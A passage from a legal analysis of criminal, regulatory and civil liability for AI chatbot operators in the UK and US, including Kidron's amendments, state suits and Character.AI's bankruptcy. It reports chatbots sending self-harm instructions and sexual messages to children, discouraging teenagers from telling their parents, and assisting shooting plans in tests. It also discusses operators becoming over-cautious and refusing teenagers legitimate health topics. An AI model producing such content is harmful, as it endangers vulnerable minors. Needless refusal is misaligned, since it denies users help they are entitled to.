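- **Assessment:** creating, supplying or making available a chatbot without a risk assessment of whether it might produce that content.
- **Mitigation:** identifying such a risk and failing to take steps to mitigate or manage it before releasing the chatbot.

The maximum sentence was five years in prison, a fine, or both. The listed content included language promoting terrorism or real-world violence, tactics and targets for either, and anything that threatened national security or encouraged activity that threatened public safety.

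*Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), a briefing by the law firm RPC, describes a longer list for users under 18, which included content that the Online Safety Act treats as harmful to children, such as pornography, bullying, and encouragement of or instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. This list clearly covers the self-harm instructions in the test scenario, but it may not cover the sexual messages, because the Act's list of content harmful to children excludes text-only pornography. If the amendment used that definition unchanged, it would not have covered much of what companion bots do.

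A prosecutor would not have had to show that the child was injured, that the bot caused the injury, or that anyone at the operator wanted sexual gratification. The mitigation offence fits the known-risk version well, because the head of product had seen the test results and a court would probably treat a risk found by the company's own tests as one the company had identified. But the clause required "steps" without requiring them to be adequate, so an operator that had added a weak keyword filter could argue that it had complied. The clause also covered only what the operator did before release. If a parent's complaint revealed the risk a month after release, the offence would not apply unless each update counted as a new release.

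Under the assessment offence, the operator in the no-knowledge version would have been guilty if it had never looked for the risk. A company can easily tell whether it has carried out an assessment, so strict liability would be fair here. But the clause set no standard for the assessment, so a page of optimistic guesses might have been enough.

### Was the production offence strict?

The production offence has no stated mental element and no defence for the operator. Read literally, it would make the operator in the no-knowledge version guilty as soon as the bot sent the self-harm instructions, however carefully the operator had tested it.

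An English court might not have read the offence literally, because courts presume that a serious crime requires a mental element. The court could have held that a defendant must at least be aware that the chatbot might produce such content.

The prosecution and the defence could each argue from the clause's structure. A prosecutor would say that the drafters required an identified risk for the mitigation offence but not for the production offence, presumably on purpose. The defence would reply that if production were strict, the mitigation offence would be almost redundant, since an operator that ignored a known risk would be guilty anyway once the bot wrote something harmful. That reply is not very strong, because the mitigation offence also applies before the bot has written anything harmful.

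The defence has a better argument based on the nature of the conduct. In *R v G*, strict liability applied to the age of a 12-year-old girl, but the defendant had meant to have sex, whereas releasing a chatbot is normally innocent. If the offence required no awareness of what the bot might write, a person could go to prison for up to five years without knowingly doing anything dangerous. A court would probably have avoided that result by requiring some awareness, and a careful operator who lacked it would then have been acquitted.

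The word "produces" is also a problem because almost any general chatbot will occasionally write something on the list, especially if a user tries to make it do so. The clause had no exception for fiction, news or education, so a villain's speech in a thriller might have counted as language promoting violence. It also covered anyone who "creates" a chatbot, which could include a student building one for coursework. A defence for operators with reasonable procedures, as in the failure-to-prevent offences, would have solved much of this. Kidron told the Lords she would work with any side of the House to improve the wording.

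### The votes and the arguments

The Lords debated the amendments on 18 March. Kidron reminded them that Megan Garcia had come to Parliament earlier that month to talk about her son's death. Kidron also cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots had been willing to help plan shootings in the US. These examples showed that chatbots can do serious harm, but not how often children in the UK encounter it.

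She mainly criticised the government's alternative, a power for ministers to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations. She said it covered only illegal content and gave families nowhere to take a complaint. Officials had told her that they planned to narrow its very broad scope later and could not guarantee what the final rules would cover. She also argued that adding duties to the Act would achieve little if Ofcom did not enforce it, and said the Act had so far led to one fine of £55,000. This understated the record, since Ofcom had fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million in December 2025. She may have been counting only fines that companies had paid.

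Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, said he shared the aim of protecting children but wanted time to consult and get the rules right. He pointed out that Parliament could reject the regulations. Kidron answered that one minister would have the power to rewrite an Act that Parliament had spent years debating.

The Lords approved her amendments that day. The House of Commons rejected them on 14 April, according to *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (Figueiredo, 2026). In the same debate, MPs backed criminal liability for senior technology executives whose companies fail to comply with online safety enforcement over intimate images. MPs were therefore willing to threaten executives with prosecution for defying a regulator, but not for what a product wrote.

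On 16 April, Kidron asked the Lords to insist on the amendments. The government had already offered to report on its progress by the end of the year, which she dismissed as a sign of "process not action". Hanson said the two sides disagreed only about what would be "most effective and enforceable". Kidron again pressed for a vote, according to Parallel Parliament.

Her offences did not become law. Part 17 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* instead provides for the regulation-making power and the report that the government had offered. Some legal commentary is misleading on this point. RPC's June briefing still describes the amendments as on their way to the Commons, which had rejected them two months earlier.

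The government had good reason to reject the production offence as drafted, but the assessment offence was much easier to defend. Ministers could have accepted a version that set a standard for the assessment, which would have given operators a clear duty while Parliament waited for the regulations.

### The power in section 248

Section 248 lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or assist certain serious crimes. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if only part of it can. Ministers can therefore cover a standalone companion bot. They can also exempt whole types of service.

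The regulations can require AI companies to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, as social networks and search engines must. They can require companies to report child sexual abuse material, give Ofcom its usual powers to demand information and impose fines, and cover foreign services with links to the UK.

Both Houses must approve these regulations, so Kidron overstated the problem when she complained that Parliament would have no oversight of them. But neither House can amend them, and the Lords very rarely vote regulations down, so in practice ministers will decide most of the detail.

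Section 249 requires the progress report by 31 December 2026, unless ministers have already laid draft regulations before Parliament. The government does not plan to lay them until 2027, so it must still give Parliament the report. The section does not set a deadline for the regulations.

The neighbouring section 247 could help if the child in the test scenario dies. It will generally require a coroner to tell Ofcom about a child's death within five working days, so that Ofcom can order internet services to keep information about how the child used them. Prompt notice could save the messages before an operator deletes them. Most of the section was not in force when the Act passed, and its usefulness in a chatbot case will depend on which services the orders can cover.

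### The consultation of December 2026

On 8 December the government began a seven-week consultation on how to use section 248. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking only how to close the gap, and propose a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee.

DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from the culture department, says the consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The department accepts that currently "two chatbots that pose a similar risk can have different protections". Companies would have to assess and reduce the risk of their service generating illegal material. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government says it will lay regulations before Parliament later that year.

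Ofcom could fine a company that failed in these duties up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Any company with less than £180 million in such revenue, including a start-up, would therefore face the same £18 million maximum, although Ofcom must keep each fine proportionate.

These fines do not require a guilty mind. In the no-knowledge version, Ofcom could fine an operator that had never assessed the risk, even if no one there knew what the bot was writing. The regulations would penalise the same failure as Kidron's assessment offence, but with a better enforcement system, because Ofcom can issue guidance on what a proper assessment involves.

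### Whose intention makes a bot's message illegal?

The duties would apply only to illegal content, so someone would have to decide whether a bot's message is illegal. That again raises the problem that a bot has no guilty mind.

Under section 192 of the Online Safety Act, a company must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. If a bot generated the content, the company considers the state of mind of the person who controls the bot, if it knows who that is, or otherwise of the person who can be assumed to control it.

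The rule works well for the case Parliament probably had in mind, in which someone sets up hundreds of automated accounts to spread terrorist propaganda on a social network. The network does not know who controls the accounts, but can infer from the posts that this person wants to encourage terrorism.

A companion bot is different because the operator itself controls it. Encouraging serious self-harm is an offence only if the sender intends to encourage or assist it, and the operator knows that nobody on its staff had that intention. On this reading, the self-harm instructions in the test scenario are not illegal content. Neither are the sexual messages, at least under the offence of sexual communication with a child, because nobody at the operator sought sexual gratification. The operator would have a duty to reduce illegal content but could say that its bot hardly ever produces any.

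A court might prefer to ask what a person would have intended if they had deliberately written those words to a child. Section 192 arguably allows this because it refers to a person who can be "assumed" to control the bot. But it also provides for cases in which the company knows who actually controls the bot, which weighs against this reading.

Ministers can settle this in the regulations, because section 248 expressly lets them amend any part of the Online Safety Act that mentions a bot. They say their plans will cover content that encourages suicide and self-harm. For a companion bot, that promise means little unless the regulations treat the bot's message as if a person had chosen to send it. This technical change may matter more to the child in the test scenario than the new category of AI services.

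### Harmful messages that are legal

Even with that change, the regulations would not cover many harmful chatbot responses. A bot that praises a 13-year-old for skipping meals, or tells her that her friends do not care about her, may not be doing anything that would be an offence if a person did it. Social networks and search engines have separate duties to protect children from harmful content that is legal, including content that promotes eating disorders. Section 248 does not let ministers extend those duties to standalone chatbots, because it covers only illegal content and the use of AI for crime.

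Ministers have another power without this limit. Section 70 of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* lets them require companies to keep children away from particular internet services or features to protect them from a risk of harm. They can also limit how long or at what times of day children use a service. Because the power covers children's access rather than what a service may write, it suits rules on ages and design better than rules on individual messages.

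The government has announced several ways it will use this power on chatbots. In June, DSIT's progress statement *Growing up in the online world* (2026) said the government would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and stop other chatbots from offering children features that enable sexually explicit content or sexual role-play. In July, the government added compulsory breaks for under-18s to these plans. It also promised to act on chatbots that give harmful mental health advice, and may ban children from some of them. Chatbots for business and customer service will be exempt.

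Which bots the sexual content rule covers will depend on its wording. In her foreword to the June statement, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, wrote of features "specifically designed" to enable sexually explicit interaction. That wording would cover a bot sold as a virtual girlfriend, but perhaps not a general companion bot that sends sexual messages in one conversation in 10,000 without being designed to. The statement's main text refers more broadly to features that "enable" such content. CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) describes the ban as covering bots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play. If the regulations included romance, they would also cover a bot that declares its love for a child without mentioning sex.

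The self-harm instructions are harder to deal with through rules on access. A compulsory break may interrupt a long conversation but will not stop the bot from answering a question in the first minute. The medicines regulator can act against a chatbot presented as able to diagnose or treat a mental health condition, but a companion bot is usually presented only as a friend. Ministers could use section 70 to keep children away from companion bots altogether, but have not proposed this. Of those who answered the government's full consultation, 80% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, though respondents chose to take part, so the figure does not measure the opinion of the public as a whole.

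The government plans to introduce the chatbot rules after the ban on social media for under-16s. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), last updated in September, says that ministers will lay the first regulations by the end of 2026 and expect the changes to take effect in spring 2027. DSIT's July document says that these first regulations concern the social media ban. DSIT promises the further regulations within a year of that document's publication, by July 2027.

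### The crime of defying Ofcom

The Online Safety Act already contains some offences that companies and their managers can commit, but these offences concern how a company responds to Ofcom. It is a crime to ignore Ofcom's formal demand for information or to knowingly answer it with false information. Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. That manager is also guilty if the company commits the offence and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

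A second group of offences applies once Ofcom has finally decided that a company broke the Act. Ofcom can then order the company to remedy the breach. Disobeying the order without a reasonable excuse is a crime if the order concerns child sexual abuse or certain duties to protect children from harmful content. The most serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison. Directors and other officers are also guilty if the company committed the offence with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect.

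These offences avoid much of the difficulty of proving a guilty mind. Suppose the Act covered the companion bot, and Ofcom ordered its operator to install a filter by 1 March. If the filter was missing on 2 March, a prosecutor would not have to prove what anyone knew about the messages to the 13-year-old, and the company would have known about the order. Neglect is also a much lower standard than the intention or knowledge that most of the older offences require, so the head of product could personally face prosecution.

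The obvious disadvantage is that criminal liability arises late. An operator could send harmful messages to children for months without committing an offence, provided that it answered Ofcom's questions truthfully and obeyed the order Ofcom eventually made. Ofcom cannot make such an order against an operator whose chatbot falls outside the Act.

The new regulations may only partly change this. They can let Ofcom order a standalone chatbot's operator to deal with illegal content. But the present offence of disobeying an order covers child sexual abuse and duties to protect children, not illegal content in general. Unless the regulations widen that offence, an operator that ignored an order about self-harm instructions would face another fine but no prosecution.

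### Can Ofcom enforce the rules?

Kidron's doubts about enforcement have become more widespread since the vote. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Act's supporters call its enforcement a paper tiger, while its critics complain that it makes companies remove too much lawful content. On 3 November, the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Nine months is a short time to judge a law that will not be fully in operation until mid-2027 (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026), but the finding does not suggest that legal duties alone quickly change what children see.

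Smith quotes Ofcom's explanation for its pace, which is that it must consult, gather evidence, consider human rights and let companies respond before it decides. A criminal prosecution would not have been much faster, because the police would have had to investigate a language model without Ofcom's specialist staff, and a jury would have had to be sure of the company's guilt.

Both approaches are hard to enforce against foreign operators. Rei-Anderson notes that 4chan, an American message board that Ofcom has investigated, denies that the regulator has any authority over it. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can act without the company's cooperation by asking a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it in the UK. An order against payment companies would cut off a companion app's income from British subscriptions. But the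 court must find any such order proportionate and necessary to prevent significant harm, and Ofcom has said that it is unlikely to ask for blocking routinely.

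## State lawsuits and Character.AI's bankruptcy

American states can punish a chatbot's operator without bringing a criminal charge. Every state has a consumer protection statute that bans deceptive business practices, and most also ban unfair ones. The state's attorney general, its chief law officer, can sue in civil court and ask for a penalty for each violation. The standard of proof is lower there than in a criminal court.

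These suits largely avoid the problem that no human wrote the chatbot's messages, because the deceptive statement is usually the operator's own claim, written by people at the company, that its product is safe for children. The court asks whether the claim was likely to mislead ordinary consumers about something that mattered to them. In many states, the attorney general does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a particular child was harmed. The First Amendment is also less of an obstacle, because it does not protect false advertising.

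Intent matters more when a state asks for penalties. Kentucky's courts can order a company to stop a deceptive practice whether or not it was wilful, but can impose a penalty only for wilful violations. Arizona and Florida also limit penalties to wilful violations, but their standard is close to negligence, because under their statutes a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

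In the no-knowledge version of the test scenario, an operator that had told parents its bot was safe without testing it could therefore face penalties in Arizona, but one that had tested it carefully probably could not. If the operator had said nothing about safety, the state would have to argue that the product was unfair, or that its age rating in the app store was a claim about safety.

### Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies

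Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026, a day after the parties in *Garcia* announced their settlement. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called Kentucky's suit the first of its kind by a state.

The Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company promised to make children's safety a "top priority" while its bots drew minors into sexual role-play and encouraged self-harm. Some bots imitated characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. Others called themselves psychologists or doctors and gave children mental health advice. A tool for parents showed how long a child had spent with each character but not the messages between them, and a child could get around it by changing the account's email address.

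The complaint has five counts: deceptive or unfair practices, unfair use of children's data, breaches of a new state data protection law, breaches of other privacy laws, and unjust enrichment. Only the penalties for deceptive and unfair practices clearly depend on wilfulness. Kentucky tries to prove wilfulness largely through what the founders knew from their time at Google, which had declined to release their earlier chatbot. It quotes co-founder Noam Shazeer as saying in 2023, "let's just like build this thing and launch as fast as we can". The quote suggests haste but does not prove that Shazeer knew the company's later promises to parents were false. Internal complaints from users would be better evidence, but several of them are blacked out in the public version of the filing.

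Kentucky is seeking the company's profits from the alleged violations and $2,000 for each wilful violation, but it does not name a total. Suppose, for illustration, that a court found one wilful violation for each of 10,000 Kentucky children whose parents had seen the safety claims. The maximum penalty would be $20 million. If the court treated the claims as a single violation, the maximum would be $2,000.

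How a state counts violations can therefore matter more than the amount it allows per violation. Iowa allows up to $40,000 per violation, but under its statute a course of conduct does not become several violations merely because the company repeats it to several people. A company that made one false promise to every parent in Iowa might owe less than one that made the same promise in Kentucky.

### The suits against OpenAI

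Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alongside its criminal investigation of the company. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints share much of their text.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings were part of that false reassurance. The states also say that ChatGPT coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents. Several states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without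 proper consent.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. They also allege a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. This claim does not generally require wilfulness, and a court can order the company to pay to repair the damage. But courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends to products. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer.

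OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has protections for young users that many other AI products lack. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. If so, that would weaken the case for new court orders more than the case for penalties, since a company can still owe penalties for a practice it has stopped.

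The states' earlier litigation against Meta shows what such suits can achieve. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The settlement ended a trial over social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. Because the case settled, as *Garcia* did, no court ruled on the main legal questions. Meta could also afford the settlement, unlike most companies that run companion chatbots.

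### Why Character.AI ran out of money

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if it could not find a suitable buyer.

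Character.AI's finances suggest that the lawsuits were not the main cause of its bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It would therefore have lost money even without legal costs, although the declaration says they contributed to the bankruptcy. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

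AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) reports that the company estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each. The auction gives a better idea of what the business was worth. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a firm called Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of just over $32 million. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the larger bid at $24.7 million. If both sales go through, the company will receive about $45 million in cash, less than 2% of the $2.7 billion in its 2024 deal with Google.

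### Where bankruptcy leaves injured families

Fortune (2026) reports that the January settlement covered several families' suits, including Garcia's. It found no admission of liability in the court filings. It is unclear whether the company still owes those families anything. If it does, they are probably unsecured creditors, as is any family that had not settled.

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts private suits against the company. An injured family must submit a claim to the bankruptcy court by a deadline. Secured lenders and the professionals who run the bankruptcy are usually paid first, and the family shares what is left with suppliers, landlords and other unsecured creditors. American bankruptcy law gives some priority to people injured by drunk drivers, but not to people injured by products. A British family claiming in Delaware would have the same priority as an American one.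 The parents in the test scenario might miss the deadline if they had not yet found the messages on their child's phone.

States are in a better position because they can continue suits that enforce laws protecting the public, and courts can still order the company to change its conduct or decide how much it owes in penalties. But a state generally has to collect the money through the bankruptcy, like other creditors. A large penalty could therefore reduce the amount available to the families whose harm it was partly meant to punish. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, penalties rank behind ordinary claims for compensation, but Chapter 11 has no such automatic rule.

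### What the attorneys general asked for

Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general submitted a notice to the bankruptcy court. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) describes the coalition as bipartisan. The notice did not ask the court to block a sale. It said that any buyer should meet certain conditions, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises. The buyer should:

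- check ages by more than a birthdate the user types in
- restrict open-ended chats with minors
- remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
- have safeguards for users in crisis
- run a privacy programme
- let users opt out of targeted advertising on all their devices
- train models on users' chats only as far as users or parents had validly agreed
- let users delete their data before the sale
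- stop making misleading claims about safety or about whether characters are human

The states had negotiated with the company over similar terms before the bankruptcy but had not reached an agreement. The states pointed out that the company's existing limits on minors were voluntary, so a buyer could remove them.

At first the states made little progress. On 30 October the court indicated that it would overrule their objections to the sale procedures. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the standard contract the company filed a week later included none of the states' nine conditions. Under the contract, state investigations would also not be serious enough to let a buyer withdraw.

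The company then chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs, which had been formed the day before, and tried to keep the identity of the bidder's backers secret. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made the company reveal the backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors. By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale, which they said included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

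On 2 December the company said that the buyer would not receive any accounts of users under 18 or their data. This addresses an important part of the states' concerns, but only for children the company has identified as under 18. In their October notice, the states said that poor age checks probably led the company to classify many children as adults. The company scheduled the court hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December and hoped to complete the sales by the end of the month.

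Injured families have a different interest in the data, because a child's chat history may be their main evidence. If the buyer does not take the minors' accounts, someone else must keep them until the families' claims are resolved. The court could order the company to preserve these records under seal while letting other users delete theirs.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it does not have enough money to pay what a court might order. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such a company has too little reason to prevent harm, because it cannot lose more than it has.

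Suppose a chatbot operator has $10 million in assets, and its bot has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm this year. A $400,000 filter would halve that chance. This would cut the expected harm from $5 million to $2.5 million, so the filter is worth buying.

Under strict liability, the operator is liable whenever the harm occurs, but it can pay only $10 million. Its own expected loss is therefore 5% of $10 million, or $500,000, which the filter would reduce to $250,000. A company that cared only about money would not spend $400,000 on the filter to save $250,000.

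A negligence rule can work better here. If a court would regard an operator with the filter as careful, buying the filter removes all of the operator's liability. The operator then buys it, because spending $400,000 saves $500,000. But if the filter cost $600,000, the operator would not buy it under either rule, even though the filter would still prevent $2.5 million of expected harm.

This weakens the usual argument for strict liability, that a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will take every worthwhile precaution. Among small operators, strict liability may affect who gets compensation more than it improves safety. Criminal fines have the same weakness, since a court cannot collect $100 million from a company with $10 million either.

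The example does not explain Character.AI's behavior, because the company had more than $10 million and its founders presumably cared about their reputations. But the company was losing so much money that a large judgment several years away might not have worried it much. Its legal fees were more pressing because it had to pay them during the case.

### Insurance, founders, partners and buyers

Compulsory insurance is the most direct remedy. In the example, an insurer covering the full $100 million would have to charge about $5 million for the year, or $2.5 million if the operator installed the filter. The operator would save $2.5 million in premiums by spending $400,000 on the filter. This works only if the insurer can check that the filter is installed and still working. Otherwise the insurer would charge the same premium with or without the filter, and the operator would have even less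 reason to buy it than if it were uninsured.

Insurers can test a chatbot fairly cheaply, but they have few past claims to help them estimate the harm. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. If the law required operators to carry insurance that no insurer would sell, it would effectively ban small operators, at least for a while.

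The UK requires most employers to carry at least £5 million of insurance against injuries to their staff. Under the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010, an injured person can claim directly from an insolvent company's insurer. Parliament could require similar insurance for companion chatbots open to children. This would help pay compensation, but insurers generally cannot cover fines or penalties.

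Families and states can also sue the founders. A company's separate legal personality protects its shareholders from its debts, but not anyone from liability for their own wrongdoing. Kentucky alleges that Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas personally wrote much of the model's code and directed the conduct at issue. The bankruptcy should not shield the founders from families who object to releasing them, because the US Supreme Court held in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) that a company's Chapter 11 plan could not release its owners from injured people's claims without the claimants' consent.

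Investors are harder to hold liable because they usually don't help design the bot. In 1991, the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders should each pay a share of any injury claims the company could not pay. No American state has adopted that as a general rule, and it could deter investment in careful companies too. A narrower option is to recover money that a company has already paid to its shareholders. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Google deal. Creditors can sometimes recover such a payment if it left the company with unreasonably little capital. The shareholders would reply that Character Technologies had enough capital to survive for another two years. Federal law generally covers only payments made within two years before the bankruptcy, which narrowly excludes this deal, but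 many state laws cover four years.

A larger partner can often pay when the operator cannot. Having Google as a defendant in *Garcia* probably made a settlement more valuable to the families, and Judge Conway had accepted that Google might be liable as the maker of a component. Suing a partner may become less useful as operators change how they build chatbots. Character Technologies cut its costs by adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of developing its own. The developer of such a model may never have heard of the operator, so it would be hard to argue that the developer took a substantial part in building the chatbot.

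The last option is an order that binds whoever buys the business. American bankruptcy courts can approve the sale of assets free of most existing claims, so a buyer can often acquire a chatbot without taking on liability for harm its messages have already caused. Kentucky has asked for an order covering the company's "successors" and "assigns", and the bankruptcy court could make the states' conditions part of the sale. In 2015, states that objected to the sale of RadioShack's customer records persuaded the buyer to accept limits on what it received. Conditions may reduce the price, leaving less for creditors, including injured families. They are still worth having, because a sale without them could expose more people to harm in order to compensate slightly more of those already injured.

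They also matter because the buyer may itself be judgment-proof. Smirks and Pangs is less than a month old, and Octave Advisors would not normally be liable for its debts. A child harmed by the same characters next year could face a defendant with even fewer assets than Character.AI.

### Could liability shut teenagers out?

Heavy liability could also make operators too cautious. An operator pays for the harm its chatbot does but receives little of the benefit when the bot answers a worried teenager's question well, especially if the teenager uses it for free. So it may stop serving teenagers, or refuse to discuss sex, drugs or mental health with them, even if those conversations do more good than harm. The eight states' complaints about dangerous medical advice give OpenAI a reason to answer fewer questions as well as to correct bad answers.

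Character.AI is the best example of an operator shutting teenagers out. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. The company described its measures as "more conservative than our peers" (quoted in Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The restriction also ended harmless uses, such as a 17-year-old writing fantasy stories with a bot. Lawsuits were probably an important reason for the change, though regulators and the press were also putting pressure on the company.

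But this ban covered only the kind of conversation that had allegedly harmed children. Teenagers could still use a feature called Stories, which Kentucky says showed explicit relationships and violence. Kentucky also alleges that children could get around the ban with a false birthdate. Since the ban may have kept out mainly children who gave their real age, it is hard to call it excessive.

OpenAI responded to similar lawsuits by building a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Common Sense Media, a group that assesses technology for families, found that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it could offer a safe product. Barring children from a general chatbot would be a considerable loss, since British children in Ofcom's survey used chatbots far more for schoolwork than for companionship.

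Operators are most likely to be too careless when they have little to lose, and too cautious when they have a lot to lose and many young users who pay nothing. A single rule will probably be wrong for one group. Compulsory insurance would mainly affect small companion apps. For general chatbots, legislators could protect operators from liability when they use reasonable safeguards and give teenagers accurate health information.
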